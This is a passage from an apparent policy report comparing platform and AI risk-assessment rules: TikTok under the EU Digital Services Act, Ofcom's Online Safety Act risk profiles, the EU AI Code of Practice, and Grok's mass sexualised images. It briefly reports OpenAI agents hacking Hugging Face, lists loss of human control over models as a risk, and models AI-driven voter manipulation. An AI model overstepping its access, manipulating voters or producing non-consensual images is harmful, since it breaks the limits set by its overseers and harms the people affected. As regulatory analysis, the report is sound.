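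A more relevant measure would be the share of users who receive, for example, more than ten videos on the same sensitive theme in an hour, with and without dispersion. TikTok would have to calculate this separately for minors and for people who had already watched a lot of such content.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. These proposals would break the loop in the simplified model. They would do less for someone with an eating disorder who searches for dieting videos and says they want more, so TikTok would still need a limit on repetition. A strict limit has a drawback too, because people who are sad or recovering may look for and benefit from videos by others in the same situation.

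According to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), a TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said the company gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The Commission had found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. TikTok could answer these findings with its own test results.

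### Does the design cause harm?

The TikTok cases depend on three claims: the feed repeats certain themes, the repetition or the endless scrolling keeps people watching, and the watching damages their health. Investigators can establish the first with test accounts, and TikTok's usage data can help with the second. The third is the hardest to prove, and the 20,000 videos cannot settle it because they do not show what happened to the people who watched them.

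For this last claim the Commission cites "extensive scientific research" and expert opinion, but it does not name the studies in its summaries. It says only that such features "may" lead to compulsive behaviour. Researchers have not agreed on the vocabulary. Carolina Are of the London School of Economics told Stokel-Walker that courts and policymakers now want to test whether "addictive" is the correct term.

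Unhappy people may choose to watch more videos about sadness, so a study that finds more distress among heavy viewers cannot show whether the videos caused the distress, the distress led people to the videos, or both. Under the rabbit hole argument, the effect runs in both directions, and separating the two requires an experiment that changes the feed for some users but not others.

TikTok appears to have created the conditions for one. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg. According to the review, the company made changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. Chase Nasca was in that group. His feed had shown him many videos about sadness and suicide before he killed himself in February 2022, aged 16. In August, US senators demanded answers from the company about his death.

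We cannot tell from a single death what the feed caused. But if TikTok randomly chose which users went without the safeguard, comparing the two groups could show how much it reduced repeated exposure. A survey of both groups could also have measured its effect on mood or sleep. The comparison would test only that safeguard, so a poor result might mean that it was too weak, not that repetition is harmless. TikTok's own data may still be the best evidence available, and regulators and independent researchers have good reason to ask for it. Withholding a safeguard from users who do not know about the test also raises an ethical problem, which publishing the results would not resolve.

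The scientific uncertainty matters less for the duty to assess risks than for the duty to reduce them. A company has to assess foreseeable risks as well as proven ones, so TikTok can be at fault for ignoring night use even if nobody has measured exactly how much harm it does. An order to remove infinite scroll for 170 million people needs stronger evidence that the change would help. The Commission could get some of that evidence by requiring TikTok to introduce changes in stages and publish the effects.

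### The evidence a company now needs

The final decisions on Temu and AliExpress set a fairly clear minimum for marketplaces. A company needs evidence about its own service and has to examine how its recommendations and promotions spread the risk. It also has to measure whether illegal products stay off the site, which it cannot do by counting moderators or removals. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026), a law firm's commentary, sums up the requirement as "robust evidence and meaningful metrics".

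The preliminary findings on TikTok would extend this standard to people's behaviour over time. A platform would have to study sequences of videos as well as single ones, the hours at which minors use the app, and whether users and parents can make the safeguards work in practice. The Commission has not yet made a final decision on these findings and may change its view after reading TikTok's replies.

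So far, the Commission has not said what share of unsafe chargers an adequate assessment could have predicted, how many products a marketplace should test, or how many similar videos in a row are too many. None of its three criticisms of Temu's assessment concerns a failure to consult shoppers, so the recital on testing companies' assumptions with affected groups remains weak.

PPC Land reports that the Commission treated the novelty of the Digital Services Act as a mitigating circumstance when it set AliExpress's fine, an argument that later companies will find harder to use.

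The Commission is also trying to replace part of this case-by-case work with a direct rule. In September it proposed the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals, such as viewing time, when recommending content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had inspired this provision. If it becomes law, a regulator will be able to order a platform to change such a feed without first proving that the platform misjudged its risk.

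## The UK Online Safety Act: risk factors supplied by the regulator

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms have to work out for themselves which features of their services create risk. In the UK, the regulator, Ofcom, identifies some of these features for them. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services with links to the UK if they are search services or "user-to-user" services, where people can share content with each other. It has no threshold like the EU's 45 million users, so even a volunteer who runs a local sports site with 5,000 visitors has to assess its risks. The Act should be fully in force by mid-2027, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026).

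### From a register to a questionnaire

The Act requires Ofcom to assess the risks that illegal content poses on different kinds of service and to put its findings in a Register of Risks. The register covers more than 130 "priority" offences. For each kind of harm, it sets out the evidence on how the harm arises and which characteristics of services and users contribute to it.

Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) condenses this evidence into two Risk Profiles, one for user-to-user services and one for search services. It sorts the offences into 18 kinds of illegal content, such as terrorism, fraud and hate. The provider answers yes-or-no questions about its service. Each "yes" corresponds to a risk factor, and the profile lists the kinds of harm linked to that factor.

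| Part of the context | Example of a risk factor | How it can lead to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Type of service | Marketplace | Sellers offer illegal goods, or take payment and deliver nothing |
| User base | Children use the service | Groomers look for children to contact |
| Functions | Encrypted messaging | Offenders move conversations to where moderators cannot read them |
| Recommendations | A feed that favours engaging content | The feed spreads hateful posts to people who would not have looked for them |
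| Business model | Few obstacles to signing up or posting | Moderation becomes less effective as the company pursues growth |
| Commercial profile | A start-up with few staff | Offenders choose the service because they expect weak controls |

Every user-to-user service has to consider its business model, its commercial profile and the make-up of its user base, however it answers the questions.

### Four steps and two levels of evidence

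Providers must take account of the relevant profile but can use their own method for the rest of the assessment. Ofcom recommends four steps:

1. Identify the kinds of illegal content to assess, and consult the profile.
2. Judge the likelihood and impact of each kind, and rate its risk as negligible, low, medium or high.
3. Choose safety measures, introduce them and record the results.
4. Report the findings within the company, monitor whether the measures work, and review the assessment at least every 12 months.

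A provider must also carry out a new risk assessment before any significant change to its service, such as adding direct messages or a new recommender system.

The rating takes existing safeguards into account, so it roughly corresponds to what EU platforms call residual risk. Each of the 18 kinds needs its own rating. Having more than 7 million monthly UK users suggests a high impact, but severe harm can justify a high rating for a much smaller service. In one of Ofcom's invented examples, a support forum for people with suicidal thoughts has 50,000 users and a high risk of content that encourages suicide.

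Another example shows that the risk can be high even when the rate of illegal content is low. A video platform has 10 million monthly users, and 0.01% of views are of hateful content. If each user watched 500 videos a month, people would see hateful videos 500,000 times a month. Ofcom rates this platform as high risk for hate.

Ofcom expects all providers to use "core" evidence and some to add "enhanced" evidence.

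| Core evidence, for every service | Enhanced evidence, for large or risky services |
|---|---|
| Risk factors from the profile, and relevant parts of the register | Product tests and results from content moderation |
| Complaints and reports from users | Advice from internal and independent experts |
| Data on users, such as age and language | Commissioned research and external audits |
| Reviews of past incidents | Consultation with users and groups that represent them |
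| Evidence on whether existing safeguards work | |

Providers should use enhanced evidence if their service has more than 7 million UK users, if they have found several risk factors for one kind of harm, or if the core evidence leaves them unsure. For example, a provider that finds several risk factors for fraud but almost no complaints about it should look for more evidence before settling on a rating.

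A small service with few risk factors may be able to complete its assessment without consulting anyone who uses it.

### An invented example: a messaging app for teenagers

Suppose a messaging app has 3 million monthly UK users, most of them teenagers. Anyone can message anyone else, and the app suggests new contacts. Profiles show a photograph and an age. Messages are end-to-end encrypted, so the company cannot read them.

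Ofcom's profile links 16 risk factors to grooming, and the app has eight of them. It is a messaging service, children use it, and it has user profiles, which people can fake. It also has user connections, direct messages, encryption and a system that recommends contacts.

These factors can combine in a single scenario. The app suggests a 13-year-old girl to an adult, who learns her age from her profile. He creates a fake profile as a 14-year-old boy and connects with her friends so that he seems to belong to her circle. He sends her friendly private messages for several weeks. None of the early messages looks illegal by itself, which is one reason Ofcom tells providers to consider how people use the whole service as well as individual pieces of content.

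Ofcom has separate criteria for rating the risk of grooming. A service would normally be high risk if children can use it, other users can message them one-to-one, and at least one further condition applies, such as the service suggesting children as contacts or profiles showing who is likely to be a child. The app meets both of these further conditions, so it would probably be rated high risk even if nobody has reported grooming.

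| Version of the app | Likely rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| As described | High | Adults can easily find children and message them privately |
| No children in suggestions or visible contact lists, and no profile details that identify them | Medium | Children can still receive private, encrypted messages |
| The same changes, but evidence of widespread grooming | High | Evidence of actual harm outweighs the safer design |
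| The original design, with terms that ban under-18s but no effective age check | High | Children can still join |
| Age checks that keep all children out | Negligible | Groomers have no children to contact |

The medium rating requires judgement. After the changes, the app still has messaging and encryption, two of the six other features that Ofcom counts. A service with "several" of the six should normally be rated at least medium risk, but Ofcom does not define "several". It tells providers to choose the higher rating when the evidence is inconclusive.

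The criteria also don't specify who can start a conversation. The company could block a stranger's messages until the child accepts the contact, and cite this to support a lower rating. It would have to show that the setting works, because a child may well accept a fake profile that has several friends in common with them.

With so many risk factors, the company should use more than its complaints data. If only one in 20 children approached by a groomer complained, 30 complaints would mean groomers had approached 600 children. The company could set up test accounts to see how often the app suggests children to adults, interview teenagers, and ask the police and child protection charities what they know.

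### How the rating affects safety measures

Some of the safety measures in Ofcom's Codes of Practice apply to every service. Others depend on the service's size or functions, or on whether it has a medium or high risk of particular harms. A messaging app that wrongly rated its grooming risk as low could avoid measures that Ofcom recommends only for services at higher risk, so companies have an incentive to underestimate their risks.

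For this app, useful measures would include removing children from suggestions, hiding their ages, checking users' ages effectively, and giving children simple ways to block and report people. Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) also called on the platforms that children use most to enforce their minimum ages with highly effective checks, tackle grooming, and make feeds safer.

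A provider that adopts every applicable measure in the codes counts as complying with its safety duties. It can choose other measures if it records how they meet those duties. Ofcom acknowledges that the recommended measures may not remove every risk, but it only "encourages" providers to do more. A provider can therefore comply while a serious risk remains.

### The first assessments

In December 2025, Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) reported "notable issues" in the 104 records it had received that year. Ofcom asked providers to assess every kind of harm, analyse their features better, show that their safeguards work, use relevant evidence and improve internal oversight.

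According to Wiggin's *What can we learn*, a law firm's commentary on the report, some providers had rated a risk as low without explaining why, even when they had identified several risk factors for it. Some had too little evidence for their low ratings. Too many had relied on the ages users gave when they signed up, and 69 of the 104 records did not name the person responsible for online safety. Ofcom praised a video games company that had moderators and user controls but still rated its hate speech risk as high because of its size and the number of reports about voice chat.

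These records came mostly from the largest or riskiest services, so they reveal little about the quality of assessments by small ones.

The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, believes that platforms systematically understate their risks. Its paper *The Online Safety Act* (2025) notes that no social media platform had rated itself high risk for content about suicide, self-harm and depression. Safeguards could justify a lower rating in some cases, but a platform with many millions of users would need strong evidence, because Ofcom normally expects a high rating wherever there is a substantial amount of illegal content.

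### Enforcement

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It opened an enforcement programme on risk assessments in March 2025. Ofcom later disclosed that three providers had neither submitted their records on time nor asked for an extension.

By the end of 2025, Ofcom had investigated 92 services. Linklaters' *The first proper year of the UK's Online Safety Act*, another law firm's review, lists the lack of an illegal content risk assessment among the reasons for fining the message board 4chan. The largest fine in the review, £1 million for AVS Group, was for inadequate age checks. None of the fines it describes was for a poorly reasoned assessment, which was the basis of the European Commission's Temu decision.

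The second round may lead to such a case. According to Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to monitor compliance with the illegal content risk assessment duties* (2025), the regulator formally requested records from 30 providers on 1 April 2026, with a deadline of 31 July. The requests covered 43 services and more than 70 assessments. Ofcom had already given these companies individual feedback and warned that it would act if they did not improve, so they will find it harder to use inexperience as an excuse.

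### Chatbots and other generative AI

Ofcom's questionnaire for user-to-user services has no questions about chatbots or image generators. The guidance does cover generative AI elsewhere. It warns about deepfakes, and its criteria for child sexual abuse material include services where users can generate images.

Suppose the messaging app adds an AI companion. The company would have to assess the new feature before launch if it could significantly affect the risk to users, even though none of the company's answers to the questionnaire would change. Ofcom (2025) promised to monitor whether providers make such assessments when they add relevant AI functions.

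A standalone chatbot that talks to one user at a time can fall outside the Act. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation on closing this gap (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (The News International, 2026) reports that the government aims to let Ofcom enforce the rules on illegal content for conversational AI, media generators and coding tools.

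Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two thirds of adults also use chatbots, and that both children and adults turn to them for companionship. The proposals concern illegal content, so they may not cover a chatbot that makes a lonely teenager dependent on it without breaking any law.

### Do supplied risk factors improve assessments?

Small companies probably benefit most from this list of risk factors. A start-up with three employees cannot review the research on grooming, but it can answer Ofcom's questions in an afternoon and learn that suggesting children as contacts to other users is dangerous. It then has to deal with that risk or explain why it does not apply.

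The common categories also make ratings easier to compare. The Molly Rose Foundation could make its criticism because every platform has to rate the same kinds of harm on the same scale. In the EU, each platform chooses its own scale.

A provider can treat the assessment as box-ticking, recording its risk factors and then ignoring them. Ofcom has complained about unexplained low ratings, which suggests that some providers have done this. Ofcom tells providers in its guidance not to apply the rating tables mechanically, but a busy compliance team may do so anyway because the tables are the easiest part to follow.

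The risk factors Ofcom supplies can also lag behind new harms. Ofcom leaves a factor out of the profiles if the evidence for it is limited, or if its link to a harm rests only on that harm's similarity to another. This keeps out weak claims, but a new danger is listed only after it has hurt enough people for researchers to document it. Providers are supposed to add risks from their own evidence, but a company that wants a low risk rating has little reason to look for them.

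The number of factors listed for each harm partly reflects what researchers have studied. The profile links social media to every kind of illegal harm, and Ofcom accepts that this may be because researchers have studied social media more. Ofcom lists 16 factors for grooming and four for extreme pornography. It therefore asks providers to consider the proportion of factors that apply and their combined effect. This is better than a simple count, but it does not correct for missing research.

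### Comparing the British and EU systems

Reviewers of both systems have found ratings supported by too little evidence, so supplying risk factors evidently does not ensure that companies investigate their own services. A marketplace that relied only on Ofcom's profile would repeat Temu's mistake of using general information about online shopping, and would not meet Ofcom's requirement that an assessment be specific to the service.

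The comparison cannot show which system identifies more risks or prevents more harm. Ofcom checked 104 records against its own guidance after the first year, while ECNL's review of EU platforms relied on published reports and focused on fundamental rights. The systems also influence each other, because Ofcom lets providers use their Digital Services Act assessments as evidence.

A fairer test would compare assessments of one harm, such as grooming, from platforms that report under both laws. Researchers could then use test accounts to check which assessment had identified the ways adults reach children. Outsiders would struggle to do this now, because the Act requires only certain categories of service to publish even a summary of their assessments. Ofcom could do it with the full records it already holds.

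## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models

Unlike social networks and marketplaces, providers of general-purpose AI models often cannot observe their users, because other companies build the models into products that the providers never see. The EU's AI Act nevertheless requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes how they can do this.

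### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The Code's Safety and Security chapter reproduces the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the Act (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*). The definition has three parts:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
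- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the provider to the companies that build on its model and then to their customers.

Capabilities count as high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises with each generation of models. The systemic-risk rules currently cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

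Reach alone does not make a risk systemic under the AI Act, unlike under the Digital Services Act. If millions of teenagers used a crude image generator to humiliate classmates, the harm would be widespread, but it would not qualify because it would not come from the capabilities of an advanced model.

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

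### Legal effect, signatories and enforcement

Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they cannot opt out of Article 55. CSET says signing brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. Samwald and colleagues are more cautious, stating that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory that formally completed every step but ignored an obvious danger could therefore still break the law.

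When the Code came out, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI supported it, and Meta said it would not sign. By September 2025, most Western providers had backed the Code or said they would sign, and only one of the largest companies had refused, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, access models to evaluate them, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). A Commission official quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* said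 the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

The Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had wanted a safety unit of 100. The Office will get some information from outside, because it has opened a complaint tool for the public and confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

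### Context as technical surroundings

Under the chapter's "Principle of Contextual Risk Assessment and Mitigation", an assessment should cover what the provider can reasonably foresee about how the whole system is built, which other software the model may become part of, and how much computing power it will have when it runs.

All three are part of the model's technical surroundings. For the dosage chatbot, a provider following the principle would examine the link to a drug database and the filter on the answers. It would not have to find out whether a pharmacist or a parent reads the answers, although the expected harm differed sixfold between the two.

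The principle makes technical sense because a model with internet access and more time to work on a problem can do things it otherwise could not, and a safeguard may fail once another company connects the model to its own software. Samwald and colleagues also require evaluators to match the model's "expected use context", but their examples are similar software and access to tools, not similar users.

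The principle does not prevent a provider from looking further, but an earlier version of the Code made the wider duty more explicit. In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) committed signatories to consider the context in which a model "may be made available on the market and/or used" when analysing risks. The matching commitment in the final chapter lacks this phrase, and references to people and institutions are now scattered through the individual steps and appendices.

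### From identification to acceptance

Signatories first write a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how they assess risks and which risks they consider acceptable. Before placing a model on the market, they go through a full assessment:

1. Identify the systemic risks and write scenarios in which each one leads to harm.
2. Gather information that does not depend on the model, such as research and records of past incidents.
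3. Test the model.
4. Describe the path from the model to the harm, and estimate its probability and severity.
5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable under the criteria in the Framework.
6. If it is not, add safeguards or restrict or withhold the model, then repeat the assessment.

Providers can consider social context at several of these steps. When identifying risks, they work from an appendix of possible sources. Most are properties of the model, but the appendix also includes the number of users, the level of human oversight, the number and motives of people who might misuse the model, and the vulnerability of the social environment. For the second step, the suggested methods include interviews with lay people, surveys and community consultations, which could cover effects on vulnerable groups. For the third, the suggested methods include uplift studies, a form of human interaction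 evaluation.

Samwald and colleagues present these methods as examples joined by "and/or". A provider could use web searches, a literature review and a panel of experts, all listed, without speaking to any users. The chapter's introductory principles support engaging "expert or lay representatives" of civil society, so a provider can choose to engage only experts. As with HUDERIA, affected people have no right to take part.

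Context has less weight when the provider decides whether a systemic risk is acceptable. For each risk, the provider defines measurable tiers "in terms of model capabilities" and may add other measures, such as estimates of the risk. It can replace the tiers with different criteria only for risks outside a compulsory list of four, so the tiers for those four must refer to capability even if the harm depends mostly on who uses the model and where.

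The provider must still take account of everything it learned in the earlier steps. It must also add a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities and users may get round the safeguards. Letting each provider decide how much risk to accept is a serious weakness. CSET thinks the order of the steps gives some protection, since a company that has fixed its criteria cannot quietly relax them just before a launch. It can still revise the Framework, but it has to record how and why.

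### Harmful manipulation, step by step

Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that providers must assess. It means strategically distorting what people believe or do by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers with persuasion, deception or personalised messages. Samwald and colleagues draw particular attention to long exchanges and to people who cannot reasonably detect the influence.

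Suppose a provider wants to know whether a political campaign could use its model to run fake accounts that talk voters into changing sides.

| Step | What the provider does | What it needs to know about people and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Writes a scenario for the fake accounts | Which apps voters use, and whether they would realise they were talking to AI |
| Model-independent information | Studies earlier campaigns and may interview voters | Which groups past campaigns targeted, and what made people suspicious |
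| Evaluation | Measures how persuasive the model is | Whether the participants resemble voters, and how long they would talk if nobody paid them |
| Risk modelling and estimation | Follows the path from a message to a changed vote | How many people reply, how long the effect lasts, and how many fake accounts the app removes |
| Acceptance | Compares the result with its tiers | Whether the same capability would do much more harm in some settings |
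| Monitoring after release | Looks for signs of misuse | What the app and the companies that build on the model have observed |

A hypothetical calculation shows how much the settings matter. In an experiment, 4 in 100 people who talk to the model switch from one of two candidates to the other. The campaign contacts two million voters, and half of those who switch change back before election day.

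| Setting | Conversations | Votes switched at first | Votes still switched on election day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from strangers; 1% of voters reply | 20,000 | 800 | 400 |
| Messages in trusted local groups; 20% reply | 400,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| The same groups, but the app blocks 90% of the conversations | 40,000 | 1,600 | 800 |

Each switched vote closes the gap between the candidates by two, so 5,001 switches would overturn a majority of 10,000. Only the second setting produces that many. The model is equally persuasive in all three settings, so a risk tier based on the 4% result alone would be the same for each.

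The missing figures describe the app and its users, so a provider that does not run the app needs the app's data to estimate them with any confidence. The provider could ask for a range of plausible reply rates and base its decision on the highest, which would be a reasonable use of the safety margin.

The case for testing capability first is also weak here. Almost any fluent model can persuade somebody of something, so a test will rarely show that a model has no ability to persuade.

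For the other kind of target, a powerful decision-maker, an assessor needs different information, such as whether a minister consults a chatbot alone or has advisers check every claim in a briefing. Reply rates among two million voters would not help the assessor in either case.

### What providers can learn after release

Signatories must monitor a model once it is on the market. Suggested methods include collecting feedback, talking to affected people, watching public forums for patterns of use, and analysing inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. A provider that runs its own product on the model must also monitor the model within that product.

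These methods would work best if the campaign used the provider's own chatbot, where thousands of similar political conversations might stand out. They would work badly if the campaign ran a downloaded copy of the model on its own computers, because the provider would have no logs and would depend on journalists, researchers or the messaging app to notice the fake accounts.

Providers must also give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This access helps evaluators find dangerous capabilities, but it is less useful for learning about voters because it does not include access to the people who use the model.

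If a serious incident occurs, the provider reports the harm, the affected group and the chain of events to the AI Office. The deadline for the first report is two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health or an infringement of fundamental rights. A provider can only report an incident once it knows that its model was involved, and it may never learn of manipulation that voters do not notice.

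### Four compulsory risks and many others

Signatories must always assess four "specified" risks:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Providers must also consider a much wider range of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Samwald and colleagues give more than a dozen examples, including harm to mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes, concentration of power, and non-consensual sexual images. The provider decides which of these risks are systemic for its model, analyses those in the same way as the four compulsory risks, and can leave out the rest.

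Whether a risk counts as systemic depends on the three parts of the legal definition. The first part, which requires the risk to be specific to advanced capabilities, excludes many risks. If teenagers became dependent on a companion chatbot, its provider could argue that older, weaker models had the same effect, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. A critic could reply that a newer model remembers more and holds a more convincing conversation, which may make dependence more common. The chapter does not specify how much worse a familiar harm must become before it counts as systemic.

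The drafting process shows how contentious this division was.

| Version | Treatment of the risks |
|---|---|
| First draft | One list of six systemic risks |
| Second draft | A list of systemic risks, and a separate list of "additional risks for consideration" that included fundamental rights |
| Third draft, March 2025 | The separate list became "other types of risks for potential consideration" |
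| Final text, July 2025 | Four risks are compulsory, and providers must check whether any others are systemic |

Torchio and Goodger report strong criticism of the second and third drafts. Opponents said that the second draft made it optional to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, although the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights alongside safety and public security. They accused the drafters of the third version of putting corporate interests above human rights.

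The final text answers part of this criticism, since a provider can no longer dismiss the wider risks without examining them. But Torchio and Goodger go too far in concluding that the text no longer distinguishes between systemic risks. A provider can determine that discrimination by its model is not systemic, but it cannot do the same for cyberattacks. They also want discrimination added to the appendix, but it already appears there among the examples, and moving it to the compulsory list would make more difference.

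In an August 2026 announcement, the Commission mentioned "threats to fundamental rights" in the same sentence as the four compulsory risks. This may indicate what the AI Office will ask about, although the announcement does not amend the Code.

### How far a provider can be expected to look

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter defended a narrow scope in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers but expected hundreds of models to pass the computing threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to apply the systemic-risk duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Torchio and Goodger, who favour broader protection, also accept that too wide a definition could burden developers and hold back even low-risk models.

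Practical limits support this view. A provider whose model runs in 50,000 products cannot visit every clinic and school that uses them, and a hospital knows its own staffing far better than the provider does. Guessing at those details would leave the provider's experts less time for the dangers that only they can test for.

The argument is less convincing for a provider's own products. A company that runs a popular chatbot chooses the interface, writes the instructions and can see how often people return late at night. It controls this context and has better data on it than anyone else.

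Leaving the rest to deployers works only if deployers have duties of their own. Article 27 will require some of them to carry out assessments, and the Commission published a draft template for these in November 2026. Many products fall outside that requirement. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) calls this gap a regulatory "blind spot", because few requirements beyond transparency apply to a system built on an advanced model unless its use counts as high-risk.

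A small company might, for instance, use another firm's model to build a companion app for bereaved people. The company would have to tell users that they were talking to AI, and the AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation would apply. But it might have no duty to assess whether users were withdrawing from their families, and the model's provider might not know that the app existed.

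The Code's introductory principles offer a partial remedy by encouraging providers to cooperate with the companies that build on their models, including through agreements to share information. A provider could include such an agreement in its licence and ask large customers for the number of users, their ages and any reports of harm. It would learn much more about actual use from this data than from another round of tests, though customers may consider the data confidential and small ones may not collect it.

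### An uncertain legal category

Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, traces the dispute to the Act's concept of systemic risk. In finance, the term usually refers to a failure at one institution that spreads to others connected to it. The AI Act also covers harm that arises when a model interacts with society, which is much harder to delimit or measure.

Carey argues that the law has made scientific uncertainty permanent instead of resolving it. A regulator judges whether a model has high-impact capabilities by comparing it with earlier models, so the boundary keeps moving. The computing threshold is clearer, but on this view it is a poor measure of danger, because a model trained with less computation could be dangerous in the wrong setting while a larger one might be harmless. The Commission can amend the threshold and designate models on its own initiative, but Carey expects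 such changes to lag behind the technology.

Carey's other main objection is that the Act leaves much of the definition to the companies that create the risk. These companies took part in the consultations on the Code and carry out the assessments. Carey predicts that they will concentrate on risks they can quantify with technical tests, and cites as evidence the demotion of fundamental rights in the third draft.

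The final text weakens that evidence because it includes fundamental rights in the compulsory identification process. The prediction still looks sound, because the requirement for measurable, capability-based tiers favours risks such as cyberattacks, for which an evaluator can count successful intrusions. No comparable test exists for a gradual loss of trust between citizens.

The complaint about moving boundaries is harder to act on. A fixed list of dangers would give providers more certainty, but a list drawn up in 2021, when the Commission first proposed the Act, would have left out most of what chatbots do now. Carey criticises the concept without offering a replacement, but does not argue against regulation. Smaller changes would help, such as publishing examples of when the AI Office considers a mental health risk or a form of discrimination to be systemic.

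### How providers apply the Code

The Safety and Security Model Report that each provider sends to the AI Office should contain the most useful evidence about real use. The report must describe how people have used the model, how the provider expects them to use it, and the assumptions and uncertainties behind that forecast.

The public may see little of this, because signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticises this limit because it reduces outside scrutiny. Nobody outside the AI Office can check an unpublished Model Report the way groups such as ECNL can check the assessments that platforms publish.

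Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. A description of procedures helps a regulator see which steps a company takes, but not how the company's forecasts compare with what people did.

The clearest outside evidence comes from GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, which finds that providers assess biological risk with different methods, baselines and reporting formats, making their results hard to compare. Providers have mostly evaluated the standard public version of a model, and have less consistently considered other settings that could change the risk, such as "trusted access" programmes for selected users. GovAI also finds little information on how providers monitor and respond to new findings before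 and after release.

If there is little evidence about different settings even for a risk that providers must assess, there is probably less for mental health or discrimination, which a provider may have excluded at the start.

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office used its power to request information for the first time. It wrote to companies that provide general-purpose models, and added questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

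Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories warned that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to develop the capacity to verify these declarations, for example by checking evaluation results.

The AI Office could check claims about users in a similar way. Signatories must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months if the models' capabilities or behaviour have changed. The Office could compare the use that a provider predicted in one report with the use it describes in the next, and ask for the data behind any large difference.

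## Grok and ChatGPT: AI models inside very large services

A company that builds a general-purpose model and also runs a very large service has both the model's test results and records of what the service's users do. Two such cases arose in 2026. People on X used Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner xAI, on photographs of real people, and the European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine.

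### Millions of sexualised images

Users could tag Grok's account on X in a public conversation and ask it to alter a photograph, and Grok posted the result as a reply. Interest surged on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then until 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Many users had asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses.

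Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 of the images with two AI models and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that 65% of the total, or about three million, were sexualised images of women, men or children. The group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Neither estimate shows how many of the people pictured had consented.

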